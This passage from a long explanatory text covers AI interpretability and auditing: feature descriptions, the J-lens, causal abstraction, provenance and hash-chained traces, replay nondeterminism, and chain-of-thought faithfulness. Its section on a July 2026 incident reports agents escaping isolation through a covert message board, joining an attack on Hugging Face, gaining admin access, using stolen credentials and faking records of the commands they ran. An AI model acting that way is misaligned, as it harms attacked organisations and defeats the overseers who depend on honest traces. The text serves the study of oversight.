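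They also tested whether a description was related to the model's behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

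The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme are more often right than specific details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But these findings come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check. There is usually no text to check when a description says that the model suspects or is planning something.

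In one case, researchers did find outside evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to that language well before the model wrote any of it. The researchers guessed that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they found such data.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model holds but cannot report. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. Adding a judge that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones made the descriptions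 more accurate, but using it throughout training made them vague.

After the first 100 rounds of training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved silently. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the training objective is partly responsible. A description that repeated the input text might allow a good reconstruction, but an auditor would learn nothing new from it.

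Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, set a harder test for reading tools. They collected surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. They then showed an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or models trained to answer questions about activations.

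None of the three tools improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier audits of models trained to hide something, which a later section covers. Ordinary behaviour may be harder to explain because nobody has planted a single cause, or because much of what the tools find is already obvious from the conversation.

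The volume of output is a further limit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the published verbalisers write about 130 tokens for each activation vector, and a transcript under audit has hundreds or thousands of positions. An auditor therefore has to choose which positions to read.

### Tracing a whole computation

Labeling a feature correctly doesn't show how a network gets from its input to its output. Anthropic tried to show this with attribution graphs, presented in two March 2025 papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute that is built from sparse features and behaves roughly the same way. For one prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They remove the weak links and group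 similar features to make the graph small enough for a person to study.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to a group of features for Texas, and from there to Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore probably identified the state before answering, although it never wrote it down.

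Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even then, they captured only part of the computation. The substitute does not reproduce the model exactly, so each graph contains error terms for whatever the features missed. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Attention moves information from one token to another, so a graph can show that information moved without showing why the model attended to that token. Because a graph covers a single prompt, it does not establish what the model would do with a slightly different one.

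Attribution graphs can still help check other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The natural language descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

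### The J-space experiments

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of a small part of a model's activations that seems to matter a great deal for silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures which words a model becomes more likely to produce, immediately or later, if someone slightly changes the vector in a middle layer. On a single prompt, the result would depend heavily on the context, so they average it over a thousand prompts:

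J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(layer, t) is the vector at token t in the chosen layer, and h(final, t′) is the vector in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much the final vector changes when the earlier one changes slightly. Multiplying a vector by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce. The J-space consists of activations that combine a small number of these word directions, usually 25 at most.

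In one test, researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the readout of the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "ant" is unlikely to have simply contained the answer 6, because swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers.

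They also tested whether the J-space was special or one of many places where the concept appeared. Without using the lens, they built a vector for each unspoken concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split this vector into a J-space part, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, swapping it changed the answer on 6%.

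A further experiment shows why researchers need to test separately whether information can be decoded from a model and whether the model uses it. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so someone reading only the readout could tell that the information was present but not which tasks depended on it.

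Information can also affect behaviour without appearing in the readout. In another test, the model continued a text and broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared there.

Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced performance on two-step questions to close to zero but had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning and report, while more routine processing can happen without it. They compare this with global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of which information the brain makes consciously accessible, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

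The lens leaves a lot out. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and the readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The lens has entries only for single tokens, so the idea of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in outside text) appears as "prompt" and "injection" separately. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in a range of questions, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space would catch every harmful plan, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass it.

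Other groups have since studied why the method works. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it favours directions along which a small change has a strong and consistent effect on later layers. This explains the earlier results without assuming a workspace, though the paper takes no position on whether there is one. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the lens as a linear approximation of everything the later layers do, and proposes a correction that makes it better at finding intermediate concepts.

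*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports more modest results on another model, the open Minerva-7B. It used the lens to look for words that were active inside the model but suppressed in its answers. The lens found such words on slightly more prompts (25 against 21 in the late middle layers) than the logit lens, an older method that applies the output step directly to a middle layer. Erasing a direction linked to a false assumption made the answer worse in 3 of 25 cases. The study concludes that the lens is mainly useful for reading activations, not for changing them.

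### More than one account of the same network

All of these methods assume that there is a fact about which computation a network carries out. To make this precise, researchers use the idea of causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every relevant change to the network has the same effect as the matching change to the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

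τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, such as a network, and H is the high-level algorithm. The map ω pairs each intervention i on the network with an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same result as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that.

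One example is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and returns 1 if both checks give the same result. In a network that implements it, one hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two units have equal values only when x₁ and x₂ match, so together they represent the result of the first check.

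Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 0. Neither pair matches, so the checks agree and the output is 1. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on an input in which the first pair does match, then copies the values of those two units into the original run. Under the algorithm, the first check should now succeed while the second still fails, so the output should change to 0. If the network's output does change to 0, this supports the claim that the two units carry the result of the first check.

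But more than one explanation of a network can pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search thoroughly. They found that several circuits within one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could all pass the causal tests. A researcher who stopped at the first explanation that fit would miss the others.

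Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map τ can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights, which could not do the task. With a flexible enough map, these models still scored 100% on interchange interventions for an algorithm that solves it, because the map itself performed the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

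Geiger and colleagues give a small example of how translation can change what a system seems to contain. A second version of their four-input algorithm checks the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without checking the second pair separately. Comparing the first check with the final answer still reveals what the second check would have found. With a suitable translation, the second version therefore counts as the first, although it has no separate component for the second pair. They note that looser rules for translation may admit too many claims about what a system represents.

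One reply is to restrict the maps, either by requiring each variable in the algorithm to correspond to a separate group of units or by allowing only linear maps. This excludes the most contrived maps, but it assumes that networks store information in a simple form, which is an empirical claim and may be false for some features. The Othello results offer some support for this assumption, because a linear probe worked once the researchers had the right label. In that case, a preference for simple maps led them towards the better description.

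Geiger and colleagues instead judge an account by how well it generalises. A good account should correctly predict the results of inputs and interventions that were not used to construct it. A map that only records which activations go with which values gives no basis for predicting new cases. This requirement seems more useful for anyone inspecting a deployed system, because people can test it without first settling which kinds of map are natural. It is also hard to meet. The test by Karvonen and colleagues is a version of it for everyday behaviour, and none of the three reading tools did better than the transcript alone. Two accounts might also predict equally well in every case tested, in which case the evidence would favour neither.

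### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even a correct list of active concepts leaves out much of what an inspector wants to know. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell these apart, an inspector needs the proposition, the complete thought that the concepts form. The inspector also needs to know the system's attitude towards that proposition. For example, a system may treat it as a fact about the world that a certain group is often denied loans, or it may have denying loans to that group as a goal.

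Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to identify both the proposition and the attitude. He does not think it requires showing that AI systems have minds. A thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and these states differ even if the thermostat has no beliefs or desires in the human sense. He leaves open whether familiar categories such as belief and desire are the best ones for AI.

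His long-term goal is "thought logging", a system that records all the most relevant propositional attitudes in an AI system over time. For the refund agent, such a log might show that the model believed the trip was complete, assumed for the sake of argument that the request was on time, and aimed to close the case quickly. Probes can detect some propositions if researchers specify them in advance. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to find which name went with which country. Together, these probes could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". But the method works only for kinds of statement that the researchers have prepared for, and it does not distinguish a belief from a goal.

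Sparse autoencoders could log concepts without a list prepared in advance, but they do not generally show how the concepts combine. The J-lens has the same limitation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related.

Some researchers now use the lens to study attitudes indirectly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept false statements marked as facts in its prompt. To find out whether the model believed the statements or had only learned to go along with them, the researchers counted how often words related to falsity appeared in the J-lens. They found no sign that the model treated the statements as false. This is some evidence against hidden disbelief, but it doesn't show belief, because a model might go along with a statement without any such word becoming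 active, or might represent its doubt outside the J-space.

Natural language autoencoders come closest to the kind of log Chalmers has in mind, because they produce whole sentences and often describe what a model suspects or intends. It is harder to tell whether those sentences are true. The mouse experiment showed that editing a description can change what a model does, but it did not show that the model was "planning" a rhyme rather than just being more likely to produce it. To test for an attitude such as a goal, researchers would have to change the circumstances and see whether the model found another way to the same result. A further question is what the propositions are about, which may depend on the system's connections with its environment as well as on its internal states.

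## What an execution trace records and what it leaves out

An airline can record what its agent does with each request, even if it cannot read a refund policy from the agent's weights. The simplest record is a log, a list of events in the order they happened. A trace also shows which events belong to the same run, and provenance shows how the items in that run are related.

The sample code in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) writes a simple log entry before each action, containing the time, the session, the name of the action and a marker that it is about to begin. Yu also wants an audit trail to preserve why the agent acted, but the sample code does not record this. Reasons are harder to record than actions, because the software around an agent can observe every call the agent makes but not which of the things the agent read led to that call.

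### Entities, activities and spans

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model of provenance. PROV uses entities, activities and agents to describe how something came about. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a database record. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent in PROV is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, so a clerk, an airline and a computer program can all be agents. In the refund case, the lookup is an activity that used a booking number and generated a copy of the order record. If the agent then copies the fare into an email, the email derives from that record.

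Software engineers more often use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through many connected programs. It records each operation as a span with a start time and an end time. Spans can contain other spans, so a nine-second span for the whole refund request might contain a short one for the database lookup, another for fetching the policy page and several longer ones for calls to the language model. An engineer can quickly see which step was slow or failed. But the order of the spans doesn't show whether one step influenced another. The agent may have fetched the policy page just before it approved the refund without using anything on the page to make the decision.

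PROV-AGENT, introduced in 2025, extends PROV to AI agents. It covers prompts, responses, decisions and tool calls, and the workflow they belong to, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An investigator could use such a record to trace a wrong email back to the model's response, the prompt behind it and the tool result in that prompt.

PROV records how things came about but does not compare their contents. For example, it can record that an email was derived from a policy page, but it has no relation for whether the page supports the claims in the email. A customer who wants to contest a refusal needs to know both which page the email was derived from and whether that page supports it.

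### One refund and nine relations

Wang and colleagues propose a graph that includes both kinds of relation. Its nodes are either items with content that someone can compare, such as documents, memory notes and claims, or events with an actor and a duration, such as tool calls. An ordinary log often puts a database call and its result in one entry. The graph separates them because the call is an event, while the result is content that may be true or false.

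Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a refund of 120 euros, the difference between the fare she paid and the bereavement fare. The agent reads three items before it decides. The order record shows that she flew on 3 March and asked for the refund on 10 March. The policy page rules out refunds requested after travel. According to a note in the agent's long-term memory, she has complained twice about slow replies. The note is false, because she contacted the airline for the first time that morning. The agent approves the refund. When engineers repeat the case without the note, the agent refuses.

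The nine relations describe this case as follows.

| Relation | When it holds | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an item to a step | The model call received the record, the page and the note |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The lookup produced a copy of the order record |
| Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | A corrected note later overwrites the false one |
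| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The figure of 120 comes from fares in the order record |
| Trigger | A step would not have happened without something | The refund would not have happened without the note |
| Depend-on | A step would have run differently without something | The amount would have differed with other fares in the record |
| Support | One item's content, taken as given, is a good enough reason for a claim or step | The order record supports the claim that she flew on 3 March |
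| Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true | Her message history conflicts with the note |
| Invalidate | Later evidence with enough authority makes an earlier item unusable as a reason | A clerk checks the history, and the note no longer counts |

The note caused the refund but did not support it. To judge support, a person has to state what must be true for the step to be right. Here, the customer must be entitled to the money. Two complaints about slow replies would not entitle her to a refund even if she had made them, and the order record and the policy page count against her claim. The graph therefore has a Trigger link from the note to the refund but no Support links to the refund. A log of the run would show three reads followed by an approval, as it would for a well-founded decision.

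A note can support an action in this sense even if it is false. If the false note had said that a supervisor had approved an exception for this customer, it would have supported the refund, because the test does not check whether the note is true. The graph would show the error only after someone found evidence that contradicted the note. An auditor who took "supported" to mean "correct" would pass a refund based on an invented approval.

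An item can also support a decision without influencing it. Suppose another customer applied before travelling, and the agent approved the refund only because of a similar note. The policy page supports the refund even if the agent ignored the page. The outcome is right, but the agent might refuse the next customer who has the same entitlement and no note. Wang and colleagues also distinguish derivation from support. If the policy allows 90 days and the agent's summary gives 9, the summary is derived from the page but not supported by it.

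Wang and colleagues use the term evidence tracing for a simpler view of the graph, which keeps the links about content and leaves out those about causes and procedure. This view would help someone check an email against its sources. But it would not contain the Trigger link from the note, and two quite different runs could look the same in it.

### What software can log and what someone has to judge

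The software that runs the agent can log only some of the nine relations. It can log Use and Generate directly, because it supplies the inputs and receives the outputs. It can sometimes log Trigger too, for example when it automatically repeats a call after an error. It can't log Depend-on, because this is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. To establish Depend-on, someone has to rerun the case with the item removed or changed, or track how information flows through the system.

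The relations Support, Contradict and Invalidate require a judgement about what the items mean. A person or another model can make that judgement, or the agent can declare the relation itself by citing a source. The survey treats the agent's own declarations as the weakest evidence, because an agent may cite a page that does not support its claim or act on a note it never mentions. The same caution applies to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A trace can record this text exactly without showing that the reasoning produced the decision.

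To make an agent easier to audit, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun cases and on written rules for judging support, rather than on more detailed logs. In the airline's refund case, a record of every token the model produced would be far larger than a record of its steps, and it still would not establish whether the agent would have refused without the note.

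Rerunning a case with one item removed can also miss a cause. If the agent's memory held two notes and either would have been enough to prompt the refund, removing only one would change nothing. An engineer who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Testing combinations avoids this mistake, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of items.

People can also reasonably disagree about the correct graph. One annotator might attribute the refund to the customer's message, and another to the agent's plan to settle complaints quickly. They might also divide the run into steps differently. A score for how well a system reconstructs provenance therefore partly measures how well the system matches one annotator's habits. The survey suggests several remedies, such as accepting any graph from an agreed set or giving less weight to links that annotators dispute, but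 researchers have not settled on one.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, found by following citations from fifteen starting papers and standards. Of the 71, 24 date from 2026 and 17 had not passed peer review. They identify three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and finding the cause of a failure. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final action and any repair. Published descriptions of these systems also contain little about protecting traces from later changes.

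The second gap would matter to the airline. Benchmarks that check answers against retrieved sources do not release tool calls or memory, and neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether anyone can trace a stored item to its origin. An airline could buy an agent that scores well on all of them and still not know whether its tools could have caught the false note. These findings rest on the reviewers' own coding, without a second independent coder, and the reviewers do not claim to cover the whole literature.

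### Detecting later changes

The airline's customers and auditors also need to know whether somebody altered the trace after the event. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint, but with a good function it is practically impossible to find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

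h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th entry, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose the refund trace has three entries. The first, e(1), records that the agent read the order record, e(2) that it read the memory note, and e(3) that it approved 120 euros. The fingerprints are then

h(1) = H(h(0), e(1))

h(2) = H(h(1), e(2))

h(3) = H(h(2), e(3))

The airline sends h(3) to an outside auditor on the same day. A month later, an employee rewrites e(2) to remove the note. When the auditor recomputes the chain, h(2) changes, and so does h(3), although nobody edited the third entry. The new h(3) does not match the one the auditor holds. Deleting or reordering entries would have the same effect.

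The protection works only if someone outside the airline holds the fingerprint. If the airline kept all the fingerprints itself, the employee could change e(2), recompute h(2) and h(3), and leave a chain that passed every check.

A hash chain cannot expose an event that the software never recorded. If the logger did not cover memory, the chain would contain only the order record and the approval, and it would still be valid. It also cannot expose an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If a faulty logger recorded the refund as 20 euros, the chain would protect that figure against later changes. Wang and colleagues point out that a fully protected trace can also contain a wrong Support link.

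A record that its owner can edit is good enough for debugging, where the people who read it also produced it, but not for an audit. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes tamper-evident logs, traceable tool use, documented memory updates and versioned policies among the requirements for reconstructing what an agent did. Policies need versions because an auditor cannot tell what the agent read if the refund trace contains only the web address of the policy page and the airline has since rewritten the page.

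Keeping a trace intact can conflict with protecting the privacy of the people it describes. A refund trace may contain a customer's address, payment details and the reason for a funeral journey. The airline may want to delete these details, but an outsider may need them to check the record. Wang and colleagues suggest fingerprinting only the structure of a trace, meaning its items, links and order. This could reveal that somebody had deleted or moved a step without disclosing its contents, but it would not reveal a change to the text of the note.

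### Running the same case again

To find out whether the note caused the refund, engineers have to run the agent again, and a second run may differ from the first even if nobody changes anything. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score, repeated runs often give different answers.

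The cause is how computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 again gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions, so doing them in a different order can slightly change the scores. When two tokens have almost the same score, the change can affect which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the two answers may then differ.

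Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why the order varies in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. The batch size affects how the processor divides up the additions. The researchers asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

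The team then rewrote the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but processing was slower. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, released a version of this method and reported that it made the model about a third slower on average.

In a close case, the refund agent's decision could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same server. Neither the algorithm nor the code would show this, so it falls under what Creel calls run transparency.

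For an exact replay, the airline would need the same version of the model and of the software that runs it, the same type of processor, the full text of every prompt, and the temperature and any random seed. It would also need the memory as it stood at the start and every result a tool returned, because the live database will have changed. The calculations would have to give the same results whatever the batch size, or the airline would need a record of how the server grouped the requests. An airline that rents its model from another company usually controls very little of this.

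People can read the stored outputs to find out what the agent did, without rerunning it. To find out what it would have done under different conditions, they need a rerun, and the stored tool results may not be enough for that. Without the note, for example, the agent might look up the customer's earlier bookings, which it did not do the first time. The record contains no result for that call, so the engineers would need a copy of the whole database from that day.

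When exact replay is impossible, engineers can run each version many times and compare the results. If the agent approved the refund in 19 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it, the note very probably caused the difference in approval rates. A small doubt would remain about the original run, which might have ended in approval even without the note.

### The record of the Hugging Face incident

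In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks when many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research study what the agents had done. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good test of how much researchers can learn from a very large record.

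The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had found a way to leave messages where others could read them. The investigators had a copy of this improvised message board, which contained about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators combined the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many of these were millions of tokens long.

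The investigators reconstructed much of what happened by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The board began when one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. About ten hours later, that agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to many other agents. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received assignments from the newcomer, either directly or through other agents.

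The combined record also showed that some of the agents' own accounts were wrong. The agent that started the board apparently believed that others had discovered the same means of communication independently, but the sequence of messages showed that its own post had drawn them in. Many agents were convinced that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. According to METR, this belief drove much of their behaviour, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The transcripts showed what the agents wrote about the scorer, but the investigators needed outside information to learn that it was wrong.

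A trace normally gives no sign of the events it lacks, but the investigators could estimate what was missing because they had both the board and the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because some had gaps or ended early. This check could not cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. The investigators found signs of such messages but believe they were a small minority.

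OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set is useful for studying the attackers but not for estimating what share of all the agents joined them. After the investigators asked whether the set was complete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board.

METR found that in over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no sign of subtler falsification, but acknowledges that sufficiently good falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. A hash chain over these transcripts would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

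A chain could also have helped the investigators check whether agents had altered the message board. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages but did not see any succeed. However, OpenAI reported that by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, and it did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the record in any important way but could not rule it out. If someone had stored fingerprints of the board elsewhere each day, the investigators could have checked whether the older messages were intact.

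The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each agent and no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The transcripts don't appear to show why a large number of agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think some outside process probably shut them down, but they aren't certain.

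The greatest difficulty was that three people could not read over a thousand transcripts of this length. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysts produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description. METR expects that other mistakes remain. It believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that nobody could have read so much in the time available.

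## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied partly on what the agents had written as they reasoned. How trustworthy such text is depends partly on when the model wrote it and whether another program has since rewritten it.

Suppose the airline's refund agent refuses a request. Before it sends the refusal, its language model may write that the customer flew on 3 March and applied on 10 March, and that the policy page rules out late requests. This text is the chain of thought. The model writes it one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use what it has written in later computation. If a clerk then asks why the agent refused, the model writes a report, which can't have contributed to the decision because it came afterwards. The clerk may also see a panel headed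 "reasoning", which often contains a different model's summary of the chain of thought.

A faithful chain of thought contains the steps and reasons that produced the answer, and a faithful report correctly describes the computation that came before it. An accurate summary of a chain of thought can still mislead a reader, because the chain of thought may itself be unfaithful.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader. The three steps about the dates and the policy would convince most people even if the agent had refused because the customer wrote in Polish. Monitorability is whether a reader of the text can detect a particular property. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) applies the term to dangerous actions and distinguishes it from faithfulness. If the agent writes that it will approve a refund because of a note about two complaints, an auditor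 looking for decisions based on memory notes can find this one. The text is monitorable for that purpose even if it misdescribes how the model worked out the amount.

### Reports written after the answer

A well-known example of an unfaithful report concerns the sum 36 + 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs several tasks, including addition. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model ran two paths in parallel. One estimated the answer, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95.

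When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The method is correct, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation, but the researchers had traced a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without such a guide.

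MYCIN answered a HOW question by looking up its record of the consultation, whereas a language model answers one by producing more text, and nothing guarantees that this text draws on the earlier computation. The addition example is good evidence that a fluent report can be wrong about the method even when the answer is right, but one sum on one small model can't show how often this happens.

This addition example also shows little about reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because Claude had written no steps when it produced 95. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", its later computation could have used those tokens, and it might then have used the school method.

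Anthropic examined Claude's written reasoning and found mixed results. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The cosine result is weaker than the other two because the attribution graphs used to trace Claude's computation are incomplete and could have missed the calculation.

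### The hint experiment

Tracing a computation this way takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The hint experiment takes much less effort, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask the same question with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, they count the hint as having influenced it. Finally, they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

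faithfulness rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the hint / all influenced cases

If a hint changes a model's answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 80 of those 200, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. The other 800 questions don't count, because the reasoning needn't mention a hint that didn't change the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the most widely cited test of whether models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both.

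In a larger study, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) released up to early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints written as text changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, according to ratings by Claude Sonnet 4. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful than smaller ones.

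The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint and the method of judging. In a second method, Young first searched the text for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes", then sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
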